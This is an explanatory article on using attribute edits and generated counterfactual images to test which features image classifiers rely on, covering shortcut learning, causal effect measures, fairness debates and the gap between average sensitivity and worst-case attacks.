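# Editing image attributes to test which features a vision model relies on

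## Why images are edited to find out what a classifier relies on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", usually with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the label fits. Developers collect a large set of pictures that people have already labelled, called the training data, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels. The resulting rule is spread over millions of numbers, and nobody can simply work out the rule by reading them. In attribute editing, a researcher tests the rule by changing one nameable property of a picture, trying to leave everything else as it was, and checking whether the output changes.

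The usual example of why this is worth doing comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the output of a commercial image-tagging service for three photographs of cows. For the one taken in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For one taken by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of them an animal. For the other seaside photograph, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

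The tagger may have learned to detect grass. If so, grass is a spurious feature, which is an image property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the cow as one of its main examples of shortcut learning, a model's reliance on spurious features that work on ordinary test data but fail when conditions change. If most cows in the training data stand on grassland, detecting grass is a successful way to label cows, and the optimisation procedure does not favour a different one.

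Three photographs can't establish this, though. The beach cows may also have been smaller in the frame, lit differently, or facing away. Beery and colleagues' main experiment used far more pictures, taken by camera traps. These are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so the background at each one hardly changes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% in pictures from locations absent from the training data. The overall mix of species was similar in the two cases, so rarer animals probably don't account for the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The gap narrowed in percentage points, but the ratio rose slightly. Something associated with the location therefore matters a great deal, even after most of the background is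 removed, but the experiment does not identify what it is.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the same kind of failure where more is at stake. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan. Because some hospitals see much more pneumonia than others, it could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

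These results date from 2020 and earlier and come from models that are no longer advanced, but the problem persists. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how current models that answer questions about images still report objects that are not there, and traces this partly to objects and backgrounds that occur together in training data. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also starts from the premise that such models remain prone to spurious correlations. Both papers propose a tool, and stressing the problem helps justify it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which proposes no remedy, audits 194 models that combine images and text and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

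### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal a shortcut

Developers normally check a classifier by splitting their labelled pictures at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. This catches a program that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split usually leaves the same coincidences in both parts.

Suppose 97 of every 100 cow pictures show grass, and only 3 of every 100 camel pictures do. A rule that answers "cow" whenever there is grass and "camel" otherwise will be right on 97% of the training pictures and about 97% of the test pictures. A slightly imprecise rule based on the animal's shape might score 96%, which is lower than the grass rule's score on this test.

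Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did very well on test pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category, which showed that it had learned position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The researchers also note that the design of a convolutional network, then the standard type for images, would have prevented it from learning this shortcut. Which shortcut a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

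What a classifier relies on also depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard classifier that differed only in their random seed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pixelation is not a spurious feature in the way that grass is, so I don't think this result is specifically about shortcuts.

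The same paper does report a comparable spread for a real shortcut in language models. Across copies of one model that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation between each copy's gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A finding about one copy may therefore not hold for another, so each has to be tested separately.

### Why groups of found photographs are ambiguous

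It is hard to isolate the effect of a suspected feature by collecting photographs with and without it and comparing error rates, because photographs that differ in one respect tend to differ in others.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) examines a well-known 2017 study. Researchers tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender on portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, and found significantly higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for other groups. But almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits have short hair, and very few of the men have long hair. Because hair length is tied to skin colour in this set, a classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man could produce much the same pattern of errors without responding to skin colour.

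Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and tested them both ways. The test with a replica of the parliamentary portraits linked the errors to gender and skin colour. The test with artificial faces, which varied in chosen attributes while the others stayed roughly constant, linked them to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The portrait test measures which people in that population are misclassified, which may matter most to someone deciding whether to deploy the system. But it is a poor guide to which property produces the errors, and so to what an engineer should fix.

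In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) consider it almost impossible to collect a balanced set of photographs. Every group needs enough people, and the groups have to match in age, lighting, pose and so on. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, some of which rarely occur in photographs.

### What saliency maps show

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a picture, brighter where the pixels had more influence on the model's output. Some methods compute it from how much the score would shift if each pixel changed very slightly. Others cover parts of the picture and measure how the score changes.

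A heat map that is bright on the pasture in a cow picture gives a useful hint, but one that is bright on the cow leaves a lot open, because a map shows only a location and every location has several properties. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird that a model correctly labels as a Northern Flicker. The map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the colour of these parts mattered, or their shape, or both. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a classifier labels "shovel". A heat map of that picture doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's own method, which looks for recurring visual concepts inside the model, suggests that the classifier matched the lunar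 soil to dirt and the spacesuit to the ski pants people wear when they shovel snow.

The maps may also be unreliable about location. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on models they had deliberately made defective. They planted a signal in the training pictures of one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of the youngest patients, or a blurred background. The maps highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it in models that ignored it. They did badly on the blur.

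In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been warned about the planted signals did not conclusively reject the defective models, whichever type of explanation they received. Among those who had been warned, only users of a concept-based method, which does not produce saliency maps, conclusively rejected the models.

Adebayo and colleagues edited images to establish which models relied on the tag, which gave them a ground truth for judging the explanations. They added the tag to pictures that a model had placed in other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the class that had carried the tag in training. They classed a model as defective if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

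### The attribute edit

An attribute edit changes one nameable property of an image and is meant to leave everything else as it was. The original and edited versions form a matched pair. The idea predates both image generators and its use on machines. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, compares it to a hiring experiment in which science faculty assessed résumés for a lab manager's job. The résumés were identical except that some carried the name John and others Jennifer. The faculty favoured John, and the name had to be responsible because nothing else differed.

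An audit, in the sense used here, is a test that measures how a model's output depends on chosen attributes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, carried out an early one on a classifier that detects smiles, and it shows the four steps:

1. Choose an attribute. Denton and colleagues took properties such as beards, heavy make-up and apparent youth, most of which ought to have no bearing on whether a face is smiling.
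2. Edit the image. The same face should appear with and without the beard, with the mouth unchanged. This is the hard step, and most of what can go wrong with an audit goes wrong here.
3. Query the model with both versions. Only the output is needed, so this also works on a commercial service whose internals are secret.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat over many pairs, since any single face may be a fluke.

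In the cow example, the edit would replace the grass behind a cow with sand and keep the animal, its size and its pose the same. If the score for "cow" then collapsed, the cow's size in the frame could not explain the drop. The difference in score counts as a causal estimate only to the extent that the edit changes nothing but the background. An audit differs from an adversarial attack, which searches for any change that makes the model fail.

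Somebody has to think of an attribute before editing can show that a classifier relies on it, a weakness editing shares with the explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested. An audit that edits only beards and make-up will not show that a classifier relies on the colour of the wall behind the face.

### Generators

For a long time, the second step limited this approach. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention an earlier study that altered skin colour in photographs of real faces, but extending the method to attributes such as hair length proved too laborious. This changed with the arrival of generators, which are models that produce realistic images. Two kinds of generator are relevant here.

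A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is needed. The same code always gives the same image, and a small change to the code gives a slightly different image. Researchers can often find a latent direction, which is a way of shifting the code that gradually changes mostly one attribute, such as a face's age or whether it has a beard. To edit a photograph that did not come from the generator, they first have to find a code that approximately reproduces it. Denton and colleagues trained a separate network, an encoder, to estimate such codes.

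A diffusion model starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. Developers train it by adding noise to real images and having the network learn to remove it. In most current systems, a written description guides each step, so "a cow on a beach" and "a cow in a meadow" produce different pictures from the same starting noise. To edit an existing photograph, one can add noise to it, then remove the noise using a new description.

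Both kinds of generator learn from collections of images, including the coincidental patterns in them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their face generator mostly produced Caucasian-looking faces, as expected from the photographs it was trained on.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

An audit measures how strongly a model's output depends on an attribute, but it doesn't determine whether that dependence is a fault. A smile detector that responds to the shape of the mouth is working as intended. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of attributes expresses a normative view of what should be irrelevant to smiling. Adebayo and colleagues leave it to experts in the relevant field to decide whether a dependence is a fault.

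Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it does not carry over to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it does social harm (80), or that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one objection.

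These grounds don't always agree, and they change with the task. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a man holding up a fish. Its label is "tench", so the man counts as background. ImageNet has no "angler" class, but if it did, the man would be the relevant part of the same picture.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a skin cancer classifier relied strongly on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink is excellent evidence in the existing photographs because it records a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the image. But there is no ink in a clinic that runs the classifier before any doctor has examined the patient. Erasing the ink would reveal that the classifier depends on it, but the size of the effect would be the same whatever the classifier's intended use.

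## What a pair of matched images measures

If f is the classifier, f(original) is its score for a photograph and f(edited) is its score for the altered version. The same pixels always produce the same score, so any difference between the two scores must be caused by something in the edit. This makes a classifier easier to experiment on than a patient, whom a doctor can never observe both with and without a treatment at the same time.

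The effect of an attribute is the average of these differences over many pairs:

effect = average of [ f(edited) − f(original) ]

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines this quantity in Judea Pearl's notation, where do(grass = present) means that someone puts grass in the image rather than finding a photograph that already has some. The effect is the average score under do(grass = present) minus the average score under do(grass = absent). The average score difference across matched pairs equals this effect if each edit changed only that attribute, which real edits often fail to do, as a later section describes. The result is a causal finding only about this classifier on the kind of photograph tested, not about cows.

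### From pairs to a number

Suppose replacing grass with sand raises the score for "cow" by 0.2 in one photograph and lowers it by 0.2 in another. The signed mean change is zero, but the mean absolute change, which ignores the signs, is 0.2. The signed mean shows whether changing an attribute shifts scores in a consistent direction, but it can be zero even for a classifier that responds strongly to every edit.

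The mean absolute change in score has the opposite fault, because noise doesn't cancel out when the signs are dropped. Passing a photograph through a generator usually shifts the score a little, even without an edit. Auditors therefore need to compare edits with a null edit, which applies the same processing but changes no attribute.

Direction also matters for flip rates, the share of pairs on which the decision changes. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, audited a classifier that labels portraits of celebrities as attractive or not. Brightening the portraits changed 19.2% of the labels, split almost evenly between the two directions. Editing them to have brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6%, and 94% of those changes were towards "attractive". The researchers subtract the flips in one direction from the flips in the other,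 which gives −0.001 for brightness and 0.164 for the hair and skin edit. This difference is a sensible measure of bias, but on its own it would make the classifier appear unaffected by brightness.

A flip rate also depends on where the scores start. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't. And if the classifier already labels 95 of 100 beardless faces "attractive", adding a beard can change the label to "attractive" for at most five more. If it does so for four, the flip rate towards "attractive" is only 4%, even though the edit changed the label of 80% of the faces that could have flipped that way. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) report the kind of figure that is 80% here, and call it the probability of sufficiency. They also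 report a probability of necessity, which is the share of faces with both the attribute and the favourable label that lose the label when the attribute is removed.

Users of a classifier often care most about the change in accuracy. This measure only makes sense if the edit doesn't change the correct label. It can also miss many changed predictions, since accuracy stays the same when an edit makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct.

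Comparing effects between classifiers takes more care, since one network's scores may range much more widely than another's. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, audited classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Their diffusion model has seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist for examining skin lesions, and they moved one setting from 0 to 1 while holding the other six fixed. As a control, they audited a network trained on shuffled labels, which can't have learned anything about melanoma. Its largest response was only about 2% of the median for the real melanoma classifiers, but its scores hardly varied for any picture. Dividing each network's response by the spread of its scores on real photographs raised the figure to 47%.

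### Counting photographs, not edits

Suppose a researcher places each of 100 cows on 20 beaches, which yields 2,000 pairs. The 20 pairs from one photograph share a cow, a pose and a size. If the classifier can't recognise that cow without grass, it will probably fail on most of the 20 beaches, so the sample is closer to 100 observations than to 2,000. If the 20 differences for each cow were identical, treating all 2,000 as independent would make the margin of error about 4.5 times too small (the square root of 20).

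The remedy is to average the differences for each source photograph and then compute the standard error from the 100 averages. Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on one reading test rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when he accounted for this. Another method is to resample the source photographs, keeping all the edits of each photograph together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases.

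For some claims, even the photograph is the wrong unit of analysis. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 networks on shuffled labels, and a standard significance test still found a positive effect in 13% of cases. The test's sample consisted of series of generated images, so it could show that a particular network responded to a setting, but not that learning about melanoma had caused the response. Among the melanoma classifiers trained on real labels, retraining with a new random seed changed the effects by about as much as the margin of error computed from the images. However, increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers, which covered three network designs with five seeds each.

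### A confounded comparison, worked through

Take a classifier that loses 10 points of accuracy when the background is a beach and 25 points when the animal is small in the frame. People photograph animals on beaches from further away, so 80% of the beach photographs show a small animal, and none of the grass photographs do. If accuracy is 95% for a large animal on grass, the rest follows:

| Background | Large animal | Small animal | Share small | Accuracy on the photographs as found |
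|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 95% | 70% | 0% | 95% |
| Beach | 85% | 60% | 80% | 65% |

Accuracy differs by 30 points between the two groups of found photographs. Replacing the grass behind an animal with a beach, while keeping the same animal at the same size, changes accuracy by 10 points. The other 20 points come from size (80% of 25), which is a confounder because it differs between the groups and also affects accuracy.

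As with the parliamentary portraits, the raw gap matters for deployment and the matched effect matters for repair. The example assumes that the effects of animal size and background add up. If small animals were especially hard to see against sand, the matched edit would have a larger effect on photographs of small animals than on those of large ones, and the average effect would depend on which photographs the auditor started from.

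Goyal and colleagues found the same overstatement in networks they trained for the purpose. They pasted an object into 60% of the bathroom pictures and 40% of the shower pictures in a training set. The network's average score for "bathroom" differed by 0.23 between test pictures with and without the object, but adding or removing the object in the same picture changed the score by only 0.13. In a simpler task, telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, a similar imbalance in colour produced a gap of 0.21 between the average scores for pictures of different colours, even though colour had no effect on the network.

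A small matched effect doesn't guarantee a small raw gap. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, trained a classifier to detect blond hair and penalised it for responding differently to a face and a version edited to look like the other sex. The flip rate on such pairs fell from 10.3% with ordinary training to 2.5% with the penalty. But among faces with the same true label, the largest difference between women and men in how often the classifier gave a particular answer rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.

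The researchers attribute this to features that correlate with sex but that the edit doesn't change, such as hair length. When they edited hair length, the penalised classifier changed its answer on 20.4% of the faces, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary one. It had apparently come to rely more on hair length in place of sex. A training method meant to limit reliance on hair length as well reduced the group difference to 13 points.

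### Changing an attribute alone, or with its consequences

An auditor can test how a classifier responds to age by adding wrinkles to a face and keeping the hair brown, or by showing the person as they would probably look in thirty years, which for many people includes grey hair. If the classifier's score depends heavily on grey hair but not on wrinkles, the first edit won't change the score, while the second will lower it sharply if it turns the hair grey. Both results are valid, since the first edit measures the effect of wrinkles alone and the second measures the combined effect of the changes that come with age.

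*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) sets out the usual vocabulary for this.

The paper distinguishes a direct effect, an indirect effect that acts through other attributes, and a spurious effect that comes from shared causes. Keeping the hair brown isolates the direct effect of age, and letting it turn grey adds the indirect effect. The 20 points due to animal size in the beach example are a spurious effect.

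A structural causal model makes the second kind of edit precise. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each attribute. The equation gives the attribute's value in terms of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. Suppose that the noise term for hair is the age at which a given person goes grey, and that the photograph shows a brown-haired man of 30. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

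1. Abduction: work out what the photograph implies about the noise. This man's greying age must be above 30.
2. Action: set his age to 65, whatever would normally determine it.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream of age. His hair is now grey if his greying age is below 65, which is likely. His eye colour doesn't depend on age, so it stays the same.

A generator then draws the face with the new attributes.

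Some attributes can hardly change without changing others. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan. The brain and its fluid-filled ventricles share the fixed space inside the skull, so an edit that shrinks the brain should enlarge the ventricles. The patient's age, sex and genes stay the same because they are causes of brain volume rather than effects of it.

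They are also why data alone can't determine what the edited image should look like. Suppose half of the younger people and half of the older people in a collection wear glasses. Ageing might make no difference to who wears them, or it might make everyone who wears glasses stop and everyone else start. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits the collection equally well and gives the opposite answer for every individual. Researchers rule out such explanations by assuming, for instance, that a higher noise term always moves the outcome in the same direction. That kind of assumption is much harder to justify for a whole image, which has thousands of noise terms.

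Dash and colleagues built these steps into a GAN-like generator. An encoder infers a latent code from the photograph, the causal model updates the attributes, and the generator produces the edited image. They compared each edited face with a reconstruction of the original from the same code, rather than with the photograph, so that reconstruction errors would not be counted as effects of the edit.

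In the researchers' main test, the diagram had no arrows between hair colour, skin tone and fringe, so the edits measured only direct effects. Black hair alone gave a bias of 0.018 towards "attractive", and black hair with pale skin gave 0.158. The researchers treat a bias above 0.05 as significant, but this threshold is a convention, not a statistical test.

The only example in which one attribute influences others is in an appendix, where age affects grey hair, receding hairlines and glasses. Making young faces old gave −0.136, and making old faces young gave +0.087. These figures include the classifier's response to the hair and glasses, so they don't isolate its response to an older face. The researchers acknowledge that the method also depends on the diagram being right.

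More recent work applies causal diagrams to large text-guided generators. In *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) describe a user who wants to add rain to a photograph of a woman in a sunny garden. One common kind of editor may change her age or pose, because those correlate with rain in its training data. Another kind preserves everything it can, so she stands in the rain without an umbrella. A causally consistent edit has to make it rain, leave alone whatever rain doesn't influence, and change the rest by the right amount.

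The "right amount" is often only a range. In one test with handwritten digits, the data and the diagram determined the probability of a side effect only to within nine percentage points. The method works with Stable Diffusion, an existing diffusion model, without retraining it, but the user has to supply the diagram. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also automates that step, which saves labour but makes the edit depend on an automatically generated diagram.

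Whether an edit should also change the things that the edited attribute affects depends mostly on the auditor's question. To find out whether a classifier relies on rain or on umbrellas, an auditor has to change one without the other, even if the picture looks odd. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues similarly that clinical plausibility matters for modelling a disease, but not for probing what a classifier responds to. Dash and colleagues disagree, because age may affect the relative size of organs and they consider it unrealistic to study a chest-scan classifier's response to age without that link. Isolated edits are better for detecting shortcuts, but an edit that includes the effects of age better predicts what happens when patients get older.

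### Following the output along the whole edit

Comparing only the two ends of an edit can miss what happens between them. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of editing a young person's hair from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict an older age as the hair turns grey, then a younger one as it turns white, because platinum blonde is fashionable among young people. If its score for "old" went from 0.2 to 0.6 and back to 0.2, the matched pair of brown and white images would show no effect.

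Their method produces a series of images instead of a pair. Text-guided diffusion editors have a setting for how strongly the instruction affects the result, and the researchers raise it step by step. They estimate the slope of the classifier's output at each step and average the absolute values. An average of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step. Because noise also produces slopes, they shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and check whether the real series differs clearly from the shuffled ones.

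One test used three networks that tell cats from dogs. Two had been trained on pictures in which fur colour indicated the animal, and the third had not. For one picture of a dog, darkening the fur gave average slopes of 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and changed both predictions. The unbiased network had a slope of 0.0099 but still classified the picture as a dog. The change in prediction therefore distinguished reliance on fur colour from harmless sensitivity to it, which the slope alone barely did. Darkening the background had a statistically significant but tiny effect on all three networks, at most 0.0006.

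The method also works without a generator. The researchers filmed toy animals on a turntable and passed the images to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space and classifies an image by the text nearest to it. Side views matched the text for the correct animal best, and front and back views matched it worst. An audit that compared only front and back views would have found little effect of viewing angle.

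Each step is a change in the editor's setting, and nothing ensures that every step adds the same amount of grey. This is a weakness because the average assumes equal spacing.

### Whether anyone can edit race or gender

The approach assumes that an attribute can change while the rest of the picture stays fixed. Some scholars deny that this makes sense for race and gender. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects detecting discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. She argues that racial categories are made up of social meanings and practices. If she is right, removing these to leave a single attribute to switch doesn't isolate race. She also argues that calling an act discrimination both describes and condemns it, so finding discrimination requires a moral theory of fairness as well as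 a measured difference.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) raises a similar objection against machine learning. Pearl quotes a court decision on the question of what an employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The post argues that this question treats race as if it were only skin type.

One attempted answer is to also count the effects an attribute has through other attributes, and to decide which of those paths are fair. Phenomenal World (2019) points out that this still switches race between black and white at the top of a causal diagram.

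Another answer, which *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists among the main proposals in social science, is that the researcher manipulates the perception of race, not race itself. This answer fits image audits better because an image classifier receives only pixels. An auditor can darken the skin in a portrait or change the jawline, and the change in score is an effect of those cues in the ordinary causal sense, whatever race and gender turn out to be.

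If this reply is right, the measurement is valid, but only for the particular cues that somebody chose. Jung and colleagues judged their edits of sex by nine features, including facial hair, the Adam's apple and the jawline. They then added make-up, which they don't consider a sex characteristic, because their editor tended to remove it when making faces less feminine. Hair length was not on the list, and their penalised classifier did well on the edited pairs while relying more on hair length. Dash and colleagues declined to edit gender, arguing that any diagram of its effects would have to build in social conventions.

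The reply also leaves open whether an effect of visible cues amounts to discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that the predominant view in causal inference defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates this with disparate treatment, a form of racial discrimination. If the two are equivalent, studies of this effect could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. If an image audit finds no effect of skin tone, the classifier did not respond to skin tone in those pictures, but it may still treat racial groups differently by responding to hairstyle, clothing or the quality of the photograph.

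## Average sensitivity and worst-case attack

An audit and an adversarial attack can give very different numbers for the same classifier and the same edits, because an audit averages over the edits and an attack searches for the worst one.

Let x be an image, y its correct label, and e(x) the image after an edit e. The loss is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. In its simplest form it is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, compare two ways of combining the losses that different edits produce on the same image:

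average loss = mean of loss( f(e(x)), y ) over edits e drawn from a distribution P

worst-case loss = maximum of loss( f(e(x)), y ) over all edits e in a set S

The classifier's overall figure is then the mean over all test images. With the 0-or-1 loss, the average loss is the share of edited images that the classifier gets wrong, and the worst-case loss is the share of original images for which it gets at least one edited version wrong. If the classifier labelled every original correctly, the average loss equals the flip rate.

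### What each number requires

To compute an average, an auditor has to decide how likely each edit is. For a wildlife camera, a defensible choice is to sample backgrounds in proportion to how often they occur where the cameras will be placed. The auditor can then report that the classifier fails on, for instance, 6% of images with backgrounds sampled this way, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The failure rate could differ for another mixture of backgrounds, or if someone chose backgrounds to make the classifier fail.

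Calculating the maximum doesn't require assigning probabilities to the edits, but every edit in the set must preserve the correct label. If one edit in a thousand paints over the cow, the average hardly changes, but the maximum may come from that edit. The auditor also needs a way to search for the worst edit. Finding a valid failure proves that one exists, but finding none may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search is weak. The auditor can only tell which by trying every edit in the set.

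A weak search for the worst-case transformation can greatly underestimate how much accuracy a model can lose. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. An ImageNet classifier was right on 76.0% of the unmodified photographs and 63.4% of the randomly transformed ones. A search that followed the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, barely below the result for random transformations. Trying all 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a grid reduced it to 31.4%.

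### Two classifiers with the same average

Suppose Model A and Model B both label the same 100 images correctly, and an auditor puts each image on the same ten new backgrounds. Model A mislabels 60 of the images on exactly one background each, while Model B mislabels 6 of the images on all ten backgrounds.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one failure | 60 | 6 |
| Failures on each of those images | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
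| Average error | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Worst-of-ten error | 60% | 6% |

Model B's failures are consistent with a classifier that needs the original background for a few images. Perhaps it recognised the cows in those six images by the grass, and so fails on any background without grass. Before concluding this, the auditor should run a null edit by pasting each cow back onto its own background, because badly cut-out cows would produce the same pattern.

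Model A doesn't need the original background, but for most images, one of the new backgrounds overrides the object. If all 60 failures occur on sand, the classifier has probably learned to associate sand with some other label, such as "camel". If the failures are spread evenly, with six on each background, a shortcut is a less natural explanation. The error rate per background would be 60% on sand and zero elsewhere in the first case, and 6% on every background in the second. But Model B's error rate is also 6% on every background, so the auditor also has to count failures per image to tell the two models apart.

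Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found a gap like Model A's. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad categories and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. One classifier identified 89.9% of objects correctly when the new background came from the same category, and 75.6% when it came from a random category. Yet 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's category. The most effective insect background caused this error for 52% of non-insect objects, and most insect backgrounds caused it far less often.

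The researchers also estimate that a classifier trained on fewer pictures needed the original background for about 35% of images, which seems more like Model B. However, they counted an image as needing its background if the classifier got it right with the original background and wrong with a random one. With only one new background per image, it is hard to tell whether removing the old background or adding the new one caused the error.

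### Why a low average is no protection

A background picked at random fools Model A 6% of the time, but someone who can try all ten backgrounds can fool it on 60% of the images.

The difference can be far larger than that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both quantities on 229 classifiers. They changed pixels slightly rather than editing attributes, so the figures don't carry over to backgrounds or hair, but they show how far apart the two quantities can be. These are three versions of one network, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles:

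| Training | Accuracy on originals | Correct answers kept under random noise | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Against attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

An attack completely separates the last two networks, which random noise barely distinguishes. For about 90% of the images that the ordinary network labelled correctly, at least 99% of the random noise patterns were harmless, but the attack found a harmful pattern for every one of those images.

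Since training against attacks also improved the averages, Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate methods for improving the average may not be needed much in practice. That seems doubtful for attribute edits. Training against pixel attacks did not make Xiao and colleagues' classifiers less dependent on backgrounds. When Engstrom and colleagues tried every rotation and shift on handwritten digits, a network trained against pixel attacks scored 1.2% and an ordinary network scored 26.0%.

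*ObjectCompose* by Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) directly compares average sensitivity with worst-case attack for edited backgrounds. The researchers used a diffusion model to redraw the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs while keeping the object. The mean accuracy of seven classifiers was 97.7% on the originals and 91.1% when the diffusion model worked from an automatic caption of the photograph. It fell to 21.7% when the researchers optimised the diffusion model's inputs to make one of the seven fail. That classifier's accuracy dropped to 2.0%. The other six scored between 14% and 32%, and would presumably do worse on backgrounds optimised against them.

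### Why a successful attack may not reveal a shortcut

The search may have lowered accuracy to 2% by finding something other than a heavy reliance on the background, such as a flaw in the generated images. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one diffusion-based editor often added visible artefacts or changed the identity of the object, so the researchers had to discard images by hand. Malik and colleagues found a similar problem with LANCE, a tool that edits photographs by rewriting their captions. Even with the background hidden, accuracy was much lower on the edited images than on the originals, so the tool must have distorted the objects.

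A random sample of edits contains such flaws at the rate the generator produces them, but a search for the worst edit favours whichever flaw most disrupts the classifier. The flaw may be invisible, since attacks on pixels succeed with changes that people can't see. In that case, the classifier fails because of a trace left by the generator, but the auditor sees only a new background and attributes the failure to it.

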